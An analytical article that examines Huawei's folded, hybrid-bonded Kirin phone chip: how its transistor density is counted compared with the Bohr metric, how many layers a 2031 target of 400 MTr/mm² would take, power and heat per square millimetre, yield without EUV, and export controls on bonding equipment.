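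Cells sit in rows of a fixed height, *H*. Along each row, the transistor gates are a fixed distance apart, called the gate pitch, *P*. Each gate controls two transistors, so a rectangle one gate pitch wide and one cell height tall has room for two transistors.

The usual formula is the Bohr metric, a weighted average of two common cells. A small logic gate called a two-input NAND counts for 60%, and a flip-flop counts for 40%. The NAND has 4 transistors and is typically 3 gate pitches wide, with one pitch serving as a gap between it and the next cell. The flip-flop has 32 transistors and is about 19 pitches wide. The density is then

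0.6 × 4/(3*PH*) + 0.4 × 32/(19*PH*) ≈ 1.47/(*PH*)

In the May paper, He Tingbo uses a simpler formula:

density = 2/(*PH*)

Huawei's formula gives the density of a row with no gaps, where every gate has two working transistors. A real NAND has 4 transistors in a space for 6, and the flip-flop has 32 in a space for 38, so the formula gives an upper limit. The Bohr metric is closer to what designers achieve in ordinary logic.

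Wu Zihao of Ronghe Semiconductor Consulting argued that Huawei's higher coefficient inflates the density by 35.7%, Caixin reported in June. The cell sizes above give the same figure, since 2 divided by 1.4737 is 1.357. Dividing 238 by 1.357 gives his corrected density of 175 MTr/mm².

### Checking the formulas against measured chips

Ahmad and Wagner measured a gate pitch of 57 nm and a cell height of 228 nm in the flat Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes on its N+3 process. About 77 million such rectangles fit into a square millimetre. Multiplying that number by 1.47 gives the density they report, 113 million transistors per square millimetre, while multiplying it by 2 gives 154 million, almost exactly Huawei's figure of 155 million.

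The older N+2 process has a gate pitch of about 63 nm and a cell height of 252 nm. With these dimensions, Huawei's formula gives 126 MTr/mm², which matches the density for 2023 and 2024 in the Huawei roadmap reproduced in King of Computer Media's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026).

So Huawei calculated its figures for the flat chips correctly from a formula it published. These figures describe how tightly cells could fit on the process, not how many transistors a Kirin has. He Tingbo also gives an "area utilization" of 68% for Kirin designs, which is normally the share of the area that designers fill with cells. The rest is left empty, mostly to make room for wires. If she uses the term this way, the logic areas of the flat chip have at most 105 million transistors per square millimetre.

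The choice of formula doesn't affect the percentage gain from one chip to the next. Going from 155 to 238 is a rise of 53.5%, and so is going from 114 to 175. Huawei used 53.5% in November, according to 凤凰网, although the abstract of the May paper has 55%.

This gain is more than twice the 23% that Huawei achieved between 2023 and 2025, so He Tingbo understates it by comparing it to three years of progress from shrinking transistors.

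The choice of formula affects comparisons between Huawei and other manufacturers. Caixin reports that 238 MTr/mm² would match 18A, Intel's most advanced process. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38% below that of the densest cells on 18A, which implies about 184 MTr/mm² for Intel on the Bohr metric. The folded Kirin's 175 MTr/mm² is only 5% lower, but it requires two layers, compared with one for Intel.

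techsoda writes that even the flat Kirin 9030 Pro is 10% denser than Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are on 18A. This is a misreading of Ahmad and Wagner. Their 10% refers to the spacing of the finest wires, which is 32.5 nm on the Kirin and 36 nm on Panther Lake. Those wires run inside single cells, and their spacing alone doesn't determine how many transistors fit.

### More silicon for each transistor

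Huawei divides the number of transistors by the chip's footprint, the area it covers seen from above. On a flat chip, the footprint equals the area of silicon. The folded chip has two square millimetres of silicon for every square millimetre of footprint, so 238 million transistors per square millimetre of footprint is an average of 119 million per square millimetre in each layer, 23% less than on the flat chip.

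The silicon needed for each transistor is the inverse of the density:

- Flat: 1 mm² / 155 million ≈ 0.0065 µm²
- Folded: 2 mm² / 238 million ≈ 0.0084 µm²

So folding makes the chip denser, but each transistor takes up 30% more silicon than before. Shrinking transistors reduces the silicon each one needs, which is why it made them cheaper for so long.

The published formula also can't produce 238 by itself, because it has no term for the number of layers. Two full layers at 155 would give 310. Soon after the announcement, Jason (2026), in *"Folding" the Wafer*, suggested that Huawei had folded about 70% of the chip's area and left the rest in a single layer. The later teardown makes this unlikely, because the second die is the same size as the first and covers the whole chip.

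The lower die's older process better explains part of the shortfall. With one full layer on N+3 and one on N+2, the formula gives 154 + 126 = 280 MTr/mm². Bùi reports that 8% of the lower die is lost to the zones around the TSVs. Subtracting that leaves about 270, and 238 is still 12% less. The May paper doesn't explain the remaining difference. Some of the silicon may be empty, or Huawei may have left out areas that aren't logic.

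Most of the lower die is memory, which neither formula describes. Ahmad and Wagner give the area of a 128-kilobyte block of cache on N+2 as 0.0477 mm². At six transistors per bit, that is about 132 MTr/mm² by actual count, slightly above the upper limit that Huawei's formula gives for logic on the same process. The chip's actual transistor density could therefore be higher or lower than 238 MTr/mm².

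### What happens if everyone counts this way

Huawei's method also makes other companies' stacked chips look denser. Ahmad and Wagner applied it to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor with a die from TSMC's 2 nm process on top of one from its 3 nm process, and got a theoretical density of 460 million transistors per square millimetre.

They compare this with 295 MTr/mm² for Huawei's chips in 2031, which follows the Bohr metric. If their AMD figure does too, the comparable figure for today's Kirin is 175 MTr/mm², and the MI450X has 2.6 times as many transistors per square millimetre of footprint. The calculation wrongly assumes that both AMD dies are full of logic. AMD also stacks them for a different purpose and doesn't fold single circuits. Even so, the calculation shows that Huawei can't overtake TSMC's customers in density just by stacking, because those customers can stack denser layers.

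Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, said stacking can double, triple or even quadruple the number of transistors without a finer process, according to a report that Nenni reposted in *The Truth Behind Huawei's 1.4nm LogicFolding Claim*. He called it a very good technology but no threat to TSMC, which has been working on it for nearly a decade.

### In defence of the footprint

The footprint is still a more useful measure than total silicon area for Huawei's method, which is meant to shorten wires. Wires get shorter when the footprint shrinks, even if the total silicon area doesn't.

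The footprint also determines how much room a chip takes up inside a phone. In the July version, Huawei reports that the core's footprint is 62.5% of the previous generation's, which techsoda notes could free space for a larger battery. The two layers together have 125% of the old silicon area, so the core needs 25% more silicon, close to the 30% increase for the average transistor.

Huawei used most of the space it gained for more circuits, so the finished chip's footprint is only 14% smaller. Multiplying each chip's area by Huawei's density figure gives an estimate of about 32% more transistors for the new chip, on 72% more silicon.

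Huawei's density figures for phone chips don't apply to its other products. Caixin reports that the Kunpeng 950, a server processor, is projected to reach 130 million transistors per square millimetre after a 33% gain from folding. That is still below the flat phone chip's density.

### The 2031 target: 295 or 400?

Huawei promised only to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process, but some news reports overstated this promise. Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026) reported that Huawei would match the performance of 1.4 nm chips.

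Reports also give different figures for the same 2031 target because they measure density differently. Wccftech's *Huawei Adopts LogicFolding Design for Kirin Chipsets Bringing Various Advantages* puts the keynote's target at more than 400 MTr/mm², while Ahmad and Wagner give 295. The table converts the roadmap in King of Computer Media to the Bohr metric by dividing each figure by 1.357.

| Year | Huawei's figure (MTr/mm²) | On the Bohr metric | Gain over previous year |
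|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 114 | 23% |
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | 54% |
| 2027 | 252 | 186 | 6% |
| 2028 | 266 | 196 | 6% |
| 2029 | 277 | 204 | 4% |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 5% |
| 2031 | over 400 | over 295 | at least 37% |

Ahmad and Wagner's figures of 215 for 2030 and 295 for 2031 match the converted column. Their 295 is easy to confuse with Huawei's own figure of 292 for 2030, and techsoda adds to the confusion by presenting 295 as Huawei's target.

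The target date is less certain than the target density. In the May paper, He Tingbo writes that density is rising "toward 400+" by 2031, but elsewhere she projects a rise "toward 400 MTr/mm² and beyond" between 2026 and 2035. TrendForce reports that the July version also gives the longer period. Both statements hold if Huawei passes 400 in 2031 and keeps going, but the second would still hold if it took until 2035 to reach 400.

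It's also hard to check whether 400 is the right number for a 1.4 nm process, because the May paper doesn't give a density for one. As a rough guide, the AMD comparison's total of 460 for one 2 nm layer and one 3 nm layer averages 230 per layer on the Bohr metric. Huawei's 295 is 28% higher, which is plausible for a process one generation beyond 2 nm. If Huawei had compared its unconverted 400 with other companies' Bohr densities, it would have overstated its density by 35.7%.

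According to Fortune, TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips in 2028, while Epoch AI expects them by 2029. If Huawei meets its target, it would therefore match TSMC's density two or three years later, and only when several Huawei layers are compared with one TSMC layer. By then, TSMC's customers could be stacking 1.4 nm dies too.

### How many layers would it take?

The answer depends on the process and on how well Huawei fills each layer. Today's 238 MTr/mm² is 77% of the 310 that two full N+3 layers would have. Ahmad and Wagner also estimate what SMIC could achieve with two future processes, which they call N+4 and N+5. For N+4 they assume a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, and for N+5, 53 and 170 nm. Using Huawei's formula, these are the densities that different stacks would reach:

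| Stack | Completely full (MTr/mm²) | Filled to 77%, as in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers, N+3 | 310 | 238 |
| Three layers, N+3 | 465 | 357 |
| Four layers, N+3 | 620 | 476 |
| Two layers, N+4 | 374 | 287 |
| Three layers, N+4 | 561 | 431 |
| Two layers, N+5 | 444 | 341 |

Two layers on the present process can't reach 400 million transistors per square millimetre, even if they are completely full. Three layers can if they are at least 86% full. If Huawei fills the layers no better than in 2026, it needs four.

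A better process would help, but SMIC has little room left to shrink its cells. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* describes N+3 as significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. N+4 would roughly match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process, but Ahmad and Wagner expect it to be harder to develop than N+3 was. N+5 would also require moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer, and even then two layers would have to be 90% full.

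Huawei's roadmap looks like a plan to use two layers until 2030. Density rises by only about 5% a year, and the 292 million transistors per square millimetre planned for 2030 is close to what two N+4 layers would have at today's 77%. Moving the lower die from N+2 to N+3 could account for the first part of that rise.

The jump of at least 37% in 2031 has to come from something else. Ahmad and Wagner suggest a third layer, some use of EUV, or a much more aggressive shrink with DUV. A third layer seems most likely, because Huawei can't buy EUV machines and He Tingbo expects chips with three, four or more layers over the next decade.

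That makes the target much less certain than the figure for 2026. Jason writes that no company has yet put a chip with three hybrid-bonded layers of logic into production. A third layer might also raise the density on schedule but shorten the wires much less than the second did, because its signals would have to go through the sparser TSVs.

### What equal density leaves out

If Huawei reached 400 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031, its chip would match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm chip, but the transistors themselves could still be 7 nm-class. Zhang Binlei of the firm ZICC told Caixin that clever architecture can't erase the performance gap between manufacturing generations.

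One difference is that transistors on a newer process usually reach the same clock speed at a lower voltage. Charging a wire and the gates it feeds takes energy proportional to *CV*², where *C* is their capacitance and *V* is the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 20% saves 36% of that energy. Folding can reduce *C* by shortening the wires. Designers can also trade some of the speed gained from folding for a lower voltage, but folding doesn't make the transistors themselves switch faster.

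The transistors also leak current when they are off. N+3 uses an older design in which the gate covers three sides of a thin vertical fin of silicon. This controls the current less well than the gates in the newest processes, which surround the silicon completely. Three or four layers of the older transistors would all leak within the same footprint, and the chip would have to get rid of the heat from that leakage too.

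Even within a single process, a denser chip can be slower. TSMC's 6 nm process offers dense cells with two fins per transistor and larger cells with three. The third fin lets a transistor carry more current, so designers use the larger cells on paths that limit the clock speed. The smaller cells make a chip denser but drive long wires more slowly. Ahmad and Wagner found only two-fin cells in the Kirin 9030.

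The flat Kirin already shows that density is a poor guide to performance. N+3 is slightly denser than TSMC's 6 nm process (113 MTr/mm² against 108), but Ahmad and Wagner found that it doesn't match that process in maturity or cost. They also found that one of Apple's small, low-power cores did 20% more work on whole-number calculations than the Kirin 9030 Pro's fastest core, while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5.

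That is 5.4 times as much work for the same energy. Some of the difference comes from Apple's better core design, so a newer process would not close the gap by itself. Even if folding cut the power of Huawei's core by 41% at the same speed, as Huawei claims, Apple's core would still do more than three times as much work per unit of energy.

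## Does the stacked chip use less power, and does it overheat?

In Huawei's own tests, the main blocks of the folded chip use 25% to 66% less power to do the same work as before. Most of the saving comes from a lower voltage, which the shorter wires help make possible. The chip shouldn't overheat at the speeds Huawei used for those tests. At top speed, though, the fastest CPU core probably has to shed 60% to 75% more heat per square millimetre than the flat one did.

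### Why a second tier could make a chip hotter

Nearly all the energy a chip uses turns into heat. A phone can shed only a few watts, so the total heat determines how warm the phone gets. The heat from each square millimetre determines how much hotter the busiest spots get than the rest of the chip. If designers fold a circuit in half and change nothing else, the same heat has to leave through half the area.

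Heat from the lower tier also has further to go, because it must pass through the upper tier before it can escape. The September paper on ChinaXiv describes this as the usual objection to stacking. In Huawei's face-to-face stack, the heat must first cross the wiring of both tiers, whose insulator conducts heat roughly a hundred times worse than silicon. A 10 µm layer of pure silicon dioxide would add about 7 °C for every watt that crosses a square millimetre. The copper in real wiring conducts heat well, so the actual rise is smaller.

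Caixin Global (2026) reports that heat and manufacturing defects doomed Lakefield, a stacked laptop processor from Intel. He Tingbo acknowledged in May that overheating was still a problem, from phone chips to large AI data centres, according to Counterpoint Research's *China's Huawei reveals chip design breakthrough amid US sanctions* (2026).

Huawei tries to prevent overheating partly through the chip's layout. 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026) reports that its designers avoid folding circuits that use a lot of power and put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily. They also stagger the high-power blocks so that one hot spot doesn't sit on top of another.

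The teardown that Bùi describes fits these rules. Most of the fastest core's execution units are on the upper die, with its caches below. Cache memory usually gives off less heat per square millimetre than execution units, so relatively little heat has to cross the wiring. Keeping most of the hot circuits on one tier also let Huawei fold a power-hungry CPU core without breaking its own rule. But the rule limits how far folding can go, because the paths that most need shortening are often in the blocks that run hottest.

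### What Huawei measured

The table shows Huawei's results from the September paper on ChinaXiv, except for the CPU's voltages and heat per area, which come from the July version. Each row compares the folded chip with its flat predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro, at equal performance. The DSP (digital signal processor) handles streams of data such as sound.

| Block | Clock speed | Voltage | Power | Heat per mm² |
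|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI processor, at 29 trillion operations per second | −63% | 0.85 → 0.55 V | −66% | −73% |
| Graphics processor, at 61 frames per second | – | about 0.2 V lower | −58% | – |
| CPU performance core | −9% | 1.1 → 0.9 V | −41% | −5.6% |
| DSP | – | – | −25% | +24% |

According to its abstract page, He Tingbo's September paper also includes temperature measurements, but the press accounts that go through the paper block by block don't quote any. CTB with Zhou Zhou reports that the chip runs cooler than its predecessor but doesn't give the temperature difference.

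The CPU's 41% figure was a gain in efficiency in May, but the July version changed it to a cut in power, equivalent to a 69% gain in efficiency. ZeR0 lists this change among the July version's corrections and notes that He Tingbo added a table of test conditions. A summary box in the July version still has the old wording.

The table's other figures show that the cut in power is what Huawei measured. The core's power fell to 59% of the old value and its area to 62.5%, so the heat per unit of area is

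0.59 / 0.625 ≈ 0.944

That is the 5.6% reduction Huawei reports. If efficiency had risen by 41%, power would have fallen only to 71% of its original level, and heat per unit of area would have risen by 13%.

The saving also depends on the test. The 41% comes from an internal Huawei test, while CTB with Zhou Zhou reports a saving of only 23% on Geekbench 6, a public benchmark. A 23% saving is equivalent to a 30% gain in efficiency, less than half of the 69%.

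### How much comes from the voltage?

To charge a capacitance *C* to a voltage *V*, the power supply has to deliver an energy of *CV*². Half of it turns into heat while the wire charges and the other half when it discharges. If this happens *f* times a second, the power is

*P* = *C* · *V*² · *f*

For a whole circuit, *C* is the capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle. The power used to charge it is called dynamic power, and it makes up about 90% of a phone chip's total power in typical use, according to the September paper. Most of the rest is leakage.

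Lowering the CPU core's voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 V cuts its dynamic power by 33%, to (0.9/1.1)², or 67%, of the original. To reach Huawei's figure of 59%, other changes would have to cut the remaining power by another 12%.

The slower clock probably accounts for most of that 12%. If the July and September figures come from the same test, as the identical 41% suggests, the clock also ran 9% slower. That would leave only about 3% for a lower capacitance per cycle. Shorter wires may have saved more than this, because a core that does more work per cycle also switches more circuits, which would offset part of the saving.

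A core that matches its predecessor's performance at a 9% lower clock speed does about 10% more work per cycle, perhaps because it spends fewer cycles waiting for data from the caches underneath. That gain and the 12.7% rise in top clock speed would together make the core about 24% faster, close to the 25% that Huawei claims for CPU performance. In the first independent test, however, the single-core score rose by only 14%.

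Huawei could lower the voltage because the folded circuits had time to spare. A transistor passes less current at a lower voltage, so it takes longer to charge the next wire. At 1.1 V, the slowest path in the folded core takes 323 picoseconds (ps). The flat core's clock cycle lasted 364 ps, and lowering the clock speed by 9% extends the cycle to 400 ps. Designers can therefore lower the voltage until the slowest path takes 24% longer than at 1.1 V. About half of this margin comes from the faster circuits and half from the slower clock.

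### More cores at a lower voltage

The AI processor has the largest saving, and an even larger share of it comes from the lower voltage. Reducing the voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 V cuts the energy of each operation by 58%, and all the other changes together cut the remaining energy by 19%.

| | Saved by voltage | Saved by everything else, from what remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU performance core | 33% | 12% | 41% |
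| AI processor | 58% | 19% | 66% |

The voltage could fall so far because the new processor splits the work among four large cores. Each can run slowly, and slow circuits need less voltage. Designers have long saved power this way on flat chips too. Folding made room for the extra cores, but the new AI processor is a much bigger circuit than the old one. Its power fell to 34% of the old processor's and its heat per unit of area to 27%, so its footprint must have grown by about 26%, and it also has a second tier of circuits.

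The graphics processor probably saves power the same way, since it seems to have eight compute units instead of six. A CPU core gains less because many programs consist of steps that have to run one after another, so extra cores can't share them.

### Does moving data use most of the energy?

He Tingbo credits the savings mainly to moving data over shorter distances. She compares a chip to a commuter and writes that "it is the travel that burns the majority of the energy".

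Folding should save power because it shortens wires, and shorter wires have less capacitance. It also removed more than half of the clock buffers in one module, which use energy in every cycle. It is less clear how much of a phone chip's energy goes into its wires. TrendForce reports that data movement takes more than 80% of the energy in a module of the phone chip. In the July version on ChinaXiv, however, the 80% figure describes a large AI cluster, where data travels between chips and racks, so some press accounts may have applied it to the wrong system. The 90% figure for dynamic power isn't the wires' share either, because it includes the energy used to switch transistors.

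The CPU result allows a rough check of He Tingbo's claim. Wires in a typical core became about 20% shorter. If that caused all of the 12% power saving that the voltage doesn't explain, wires would account for about 60% of the core's capacitance. If it caused only the 3% that remains after accounting for the slower clock, their share would be 15%. The result is compatible with the claim but doesn't establish it.

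CTB with Zhou Zhou argues that the pattern of savings confirms the explanation, because the blocks that move the most data saved the most. But the voltages explain most of that pattern. The AI processor's saving is 66% and the CPU core's is 41%. Without the effect of the voltages, the savings are 19% and 12%, and the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 7.

### Heat per square millimetre

Folding reduces the heat per square millimetre only if power falls by a larger percentage than the footprint. In the first folded DSP, power fell by 25% and the footprint by 40%, so it gave off more heat per square millimetre. Huawei redesigned the DSP for the 2027 chip, where it uses 47% less power than the flat version and gives off less heat per square millimetre.

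For the CPU, accounts of the July version differ on what shrank to 62.5%. Some Chinese reports say it was the chip, while techsoda writes "core die area". The figure must refer to the performance core, because the table containing it is about that core and teardowns showed the whole chip's footprint shrinking by only about 14%.

The core's 5.6% reduction in heat per unit of area leaves little to spare. On Geekbench 6, where power fell by only 23%, the same calculation gives

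0.77 / 0.625 ≈ 1.23

so each square millimetre of the core would produce 23% more heat than before.

At top speed the increase is larger. The folded core then runs at 1.1 V, like the old one, so it saves no power through lower voltage. Its clock is 12.7% faster, and its capacitance per cycle is 3% to 12% lower, depending on whether the clock slowed in the July test. Its total power is therefore between 1% lower and 9% higher than the old core's. Because the folded core has only 0.625 times the area, it produces 59% to 75% more heat per square millimetre. This estimate ignores leakage, which increases as a chip warms up.

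The AI processor does better at top speed. It reaches 70 trillion operations per second at 0.7 V, and by the same method it would use about a third more power than the old processor did at 29 trillion. Because its footprint is larger, it would produce only about 5% more heat per square millimetre.

A higher power density mainly shortens the time the CPU core can stay at top speed. It doesn't mean the core will overheat, because phones usually run a core at top speed for short bursts, for example to open an app, and slow it down before it gets too hot.

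According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, He Tingbo also argues that spreading heat over several layers can lower the power per unit of volume. This matters less for cooling, because the heat still has to leave through the chip's surface.

### Tests outside Huawei

In Geekerwan's game tests, the Mate 90 Pro Max ran *Wuthering Waves* faster than its predecessor while using less power, which supports the claim of a power saving. But the tests measured whole phones, so they can't confirm the 41% or 58% figures.

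There is also some evidence that heat limits the chip. In the first benchmark tests, the thin Mate XT 2 couldn't cool it well enough for it to run at full speed, but a flat chip might have had the same problem in that phone.

Huawei compared the flat and folded chips at equal performance and a room temperature of 25 °C. This is a fair way to measure efficiency, but it is also the condition in which the folded chip produces the least heat. A better test would run both chips at full load for half an hour with identical cooling, and record clock speed, power and temperature throughout.

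### Time saved is not energy saved

Huawei can't get the full 41% power cut and the 13% faster clock together, since both use the time that folding saves. He Tingbo concedes that τ is not a law of energy, and writes that the chip may use more power if designers use all the saved time for a faster clock. CTB with Zhou Zhou quotes her as saying that the goal of the time margin is to save energy.

Her roadmap instead raises the clock speed from 3.1 gigahertz in 2026 to 4 gigahertz in 2029, which would increase a core's dynamic power by 29% if its voltage and capacitance stayed the same. Folding more of the core could lower the capacitance, but any reduction in signal delay that is used to run the clock faster can't also be used to lower the voltage.

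More tiers make the choice harder. Suppose designers fold a flat circuit into *n* equal tiers. Its footprint falls to 1/*n*, so its power must also fall to 1/*n* to keep the heat per square millimetre the same. Now take the case most favourable to He Tingbo's argument, in which all the energy goes into wires and every wire shrinks as much as the sides of the circuit. Power then falls only to 1/√*n*:

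| Tiers | Power cut needed | Power cut from shorter wires | Voltage cut needed to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 24% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% | 29% |

So even in this case, shorter wires alone can't keep the heat per square millimetre from rising. In a real circuit, some of the energy goes into the transistors, so the voltage has to fall further. Designers can also leave the hottest circuits unfolded, as Huawei does now, or put memory on the extra tiers.

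Bonding at lower temperatures, which TrendForce reports will relax the thermal limits between layers, reduces heat during manufacturing but doesn't help a working chip cool down.

### AI accelerators

Huawei plans to use LogicFolding in an AI accelerator, the Ascend 990, around 2030. A 5-watt phone chip with an area of 121 mm² gives off about 0.04 watts of heat per square millimetre. A 600-watt accelerator with an area of 800 mm² gives off 0.75 watts per square millimetre, about 18 times as much. Folding that accelerator into two equal tiers would halve its area, so even if Huawei cut its power by 41%, the heat per square millimetre would rise by 18%. With the 66% cut for the AI processor, the heat per square millimetre would fall by about a third.

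The larger saving is plausible for an accelerator, because AI calculations are easy to divide among many slow cores. But slow cores need more silicon to do the same work, and data centres tend to run accelerators near full load for hours, so Huawei would have to give up some of the speed its customers want. Liquid cooling in data centres helps, but heat from the lower tiers still has to cross the wiring to reach it. Brady Wang of Counterpoint Research says power and heat are among the main remaining challenges, especially for AI servers.

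## Can Huawei make these chips affordably and in volume without EUV?

Huawei already makes folded phone chips without EUV and has sold them since September. But each chip needs two dies from two bonded wafers, so it uses about 1.7 times as much wafer area as the previous flat chip, even if the yield (the share of chips that work) is the same. Huawei hasn't published the yield or the cost per chip.

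Stacking gives Huawei more transistors in the same footprint without a finer process, but it doesn't make the company less dependent on SMIC's DUV machines. Each chip now has two layers of transistors to print, so it needs more time on those machines than a flat chip did.

### How SMIC prints fine lines with DUV

A DUV machine can print lines about 80 nm apart in one pass. On N+3, the SMIC process behind the flat Kirin 9030, the finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. Ahmad and Wagner inferred SMIC's probable method from cross-sections of the chip. The factory prints a line, coats both its sides with a thin film, and then removes the line, leaving the two coatings as narrower lines. A second round makes four. For the transistor fins, SMIC seems to start with lines 128 nm apart and end with fins 32 nm apart.

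The lowest wiring layer also needs two rounds, and the next two layers need one each. Every round adds processing steps, and the extra masks, which carry the patterns, have to line up with everything already on the wafer. Ahmad and Wagner saw signs of difficulty in the lowest layer, where the wire trenches narrow towards the bottom much more than in the layers above. TSMC's 6 nm process has nearly the same density, but its finest wires are about 40 nm apart and need only one round.

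SMIC's next process, N+4, would probably need two rounds of patterning on two more wiring layers. Ahmad and Wagner expect it to take longer to develop, cost more and leave less room for error than N+3. Stacking lets Huawei raise density before N+4 is ready.

N+3 is good enough for phone chips, according to TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). But TechInsights expects low yields for the much larger chips in data centres, because the process is new and limited by DUV.

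### What a second die does to yield

Chip size matters because a single speck of dust or misprinted line can ruin a chip. If defects land at random, with an average of *D* per square centimetre, a die of area *A* has *AD* defects on average. The chance that it has none is

*Y* = e^(−*AD*)

The flat Kirin 9030 has an area of about 140 mm², or 1.4 cm². At an assumed 0.3 defects per square centimetre, its yield would be e^(−0.42), or 66%. Epoch AI similarly assumes a 70% yield for an older 137 mm² Kirin, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. Neither figure is a measured SMIC yield.

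If Huawei splits the flat chip into two 70 mm² dies and bonds them, each die has a yield of 81%. Both have to work, so the yield of the stack is 0.81 × 0.81, or 66%, the same as for the flat chip. Folding by itself therefore doesn't change the yield, before any losses in bonding. The yield falls if the folded chip has more silicon in total than the flat one.

If the factory could test all the dies before bonding and bond only the good ones, it could use 81% of them instead of 66%. The table shows larger stacks at the same 0.3 defects per square centimetre.

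| Chip | Total silicon (mm²) | Working stacks without sorting | Usable dies with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flat die | 140 | 66% | – |
| Two half-size dies | 140 | 66% | 81% |
| Two dies with 25% more silicon in total | 175 | 59% | 77% |
| Two dies the size of those in the Kirin 9050 Pro | 241 | 48% | 70% |

The 25% row matches the increase in silicon for Huawei's folded CPU core. For the whole chip the increase is 72%, so the last row is more realistic. More tiers would make sorting more valuable. At the same defect density, only 34% of three-tier stacks and 23% of four-tier stacks of that size would work without sorting.

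### Whole wafers or single dies

Huawei bonds whole wafers together without first sorting the good dies from the bad. He Tingbo lists this method, wafer-to-wafer hybrid bonding, among the keywords of the July version of the paper. The factory cuts the wafers into chips only after joining them, so a good die can end up attached to a bad one. The dies on both wafers also have to be the same size, as they are in the Kirin 9050 Pro.

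The alternative is die-to-wafer bonding, in which a machine picks up tested dies and places them on a wafer one at a time. This wastes fewer good dies but is slower, and the machine has to align every die separately. The method can reach the spacing Huawei needs, at least in a laboratory. LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, describes a working test device from the French research institute CEA-Leti with die-to-wafer contacts 1 µm apart.

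Identifying good dies before bonding is also harder for a folded chip than for a stack of separate blocks. A factory can test a memory die on its own, but half of a processor core may not do anything useful without the other half. If Huawei divides circuits more finely, this testing will probably become harder.

### Huawei's yield claims

Caixin reported in early June that, according to He Tingbo, the new chip's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's. The new chip uses 72% more silicon, so at the same defect density its yield should have been much worse. To keep a 66% yield with that much more silicon, the average density of fatal defects would have to fall by 42%.

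The stacked chip could match the flat chip's yield. SMIC had another year to improve N+3, and the lower die seems to be made on N+2, an older process with fewer difficult steps. Most of that die is cache, and memory designers usually include spare rows and columns to replace faulty ones, which makes many defects there harmless. If the upper die had 0.2 fatal defects per square centimetre, its yield would be 79%. The lower die and the bonding would then need a combined yield of about 84% to match the flat chip.

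The claim also leaves out exactly what Huawei compared. The chip was not yet in mass production in May, so the figure may come from early batches. He Tingbo may also have compared the two chips at the same stage of development, when the flat chip's yield was still low.

In the May paper, He Tingbo gives a yield of "~100% with smart redundancy" for the bonding process. This figure leaves out defects in the dies, so it doesn't mean that nearly all finished chips work.

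Spare connections make such a figure plausible. Suppose 5 million contacts carry signals and each signal depends on one contact. To lose no more than 1% of chips, Huawei could let only two contacts in a billion fail. If each signal had two contacts and needed only one, about 45 in a million could fail. Huawei hasn't said how its redundancy works, but even this simple scheme would allow a failure rate more than 20,000 times higher.

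The calculation assumes that contacts fail independently, but they often don't. A speck of dust between the wafers can hold them apart over an area much wider than itself. A gap 100 µm across would break about 3,500 neighbouring contacts, probably including both contacts of many pairs. Huawei would have to place each spare far from the contact it backs up or keep the wafers extremely clean.

He Tingbo reports a TSV failure rate below 100 per million and a repair rate of 99.9%. The phone chip has about 80,000 TSVs, so up to eight would fail on an average chip. If the repair rate applies to each failed TSV, fewer than 1% of chips would still have a broken TSV after repair.

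### Who makes the bonding machines, and who may buy them

Stacking suits Huawei partly because China can still buy most of the equipment for it. Epoch AI lists the main steps and their export controls as follows:

| Step | Main makers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | Lam's machines only |
| Filling TSVs with metal | Applied Materials (US), Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
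| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu (Japan) | Few restrictions |
| Wafer-to-wafer bonding | EV Group (Austria) | No |
| Die-to-wafer bonding | Besi (Netherlands), Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation (US), Camtek (Israel) | No |

B.W. Yang, a professor at National Tsing Hua University in Taiwan, disagrees with Epoch AI. techsoda quotes Yang as saying that the US, the Netherlands and Japan strictly control die-to-wafer bonding machines and that Huawei chose wafer-to-wafer bonding for this reason. Besi's sales suggest that Epoch AI is right. China's share of those sales rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. That would be surprising under a strict ban, although Besi also sells other equipment. Huawei may have chosen wafer-to-wafer bonding for technical reasons, such as finer alignment across millions of contacts.

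"No" in the table means only that no rule covers that type of machine. Huawei and SMIC are both on the US Entity List, so American suppliers may still need a licence to sell to them.

China is also developing its own bonding machines. Naura introduced a hybrid bonder in March 2026, and Yang says that Naura and Piotech, with money from a state investment fund, can supply tools for Huawei's 1.5 µm pitch. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has said whose machines bonded the Kirin 9050 Pro. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding in its flash chips, but as Epoch AI points out, memory is easier to stack than logic because it runs cooler and tolerates more defects.

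Export controls are tighter on the equipment for adding tiers beyond the second. A third tier needs signal connections through the silicon, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and the controls cover the machines that fill them with metal.

### A US bill against DUV machines

The US considerably expanded its controls on chipmaking equipment in December 2024. *U.S., China Escalate High-Tech Trade War* counts 24 newly controlled types of machine, and the rule in the Federal Register (2024) set a compliance date of 31 December 2024 for the main equipment categories. The Netherlands and Japan have separately required licences for some advanced chipmaking machines since 2023.

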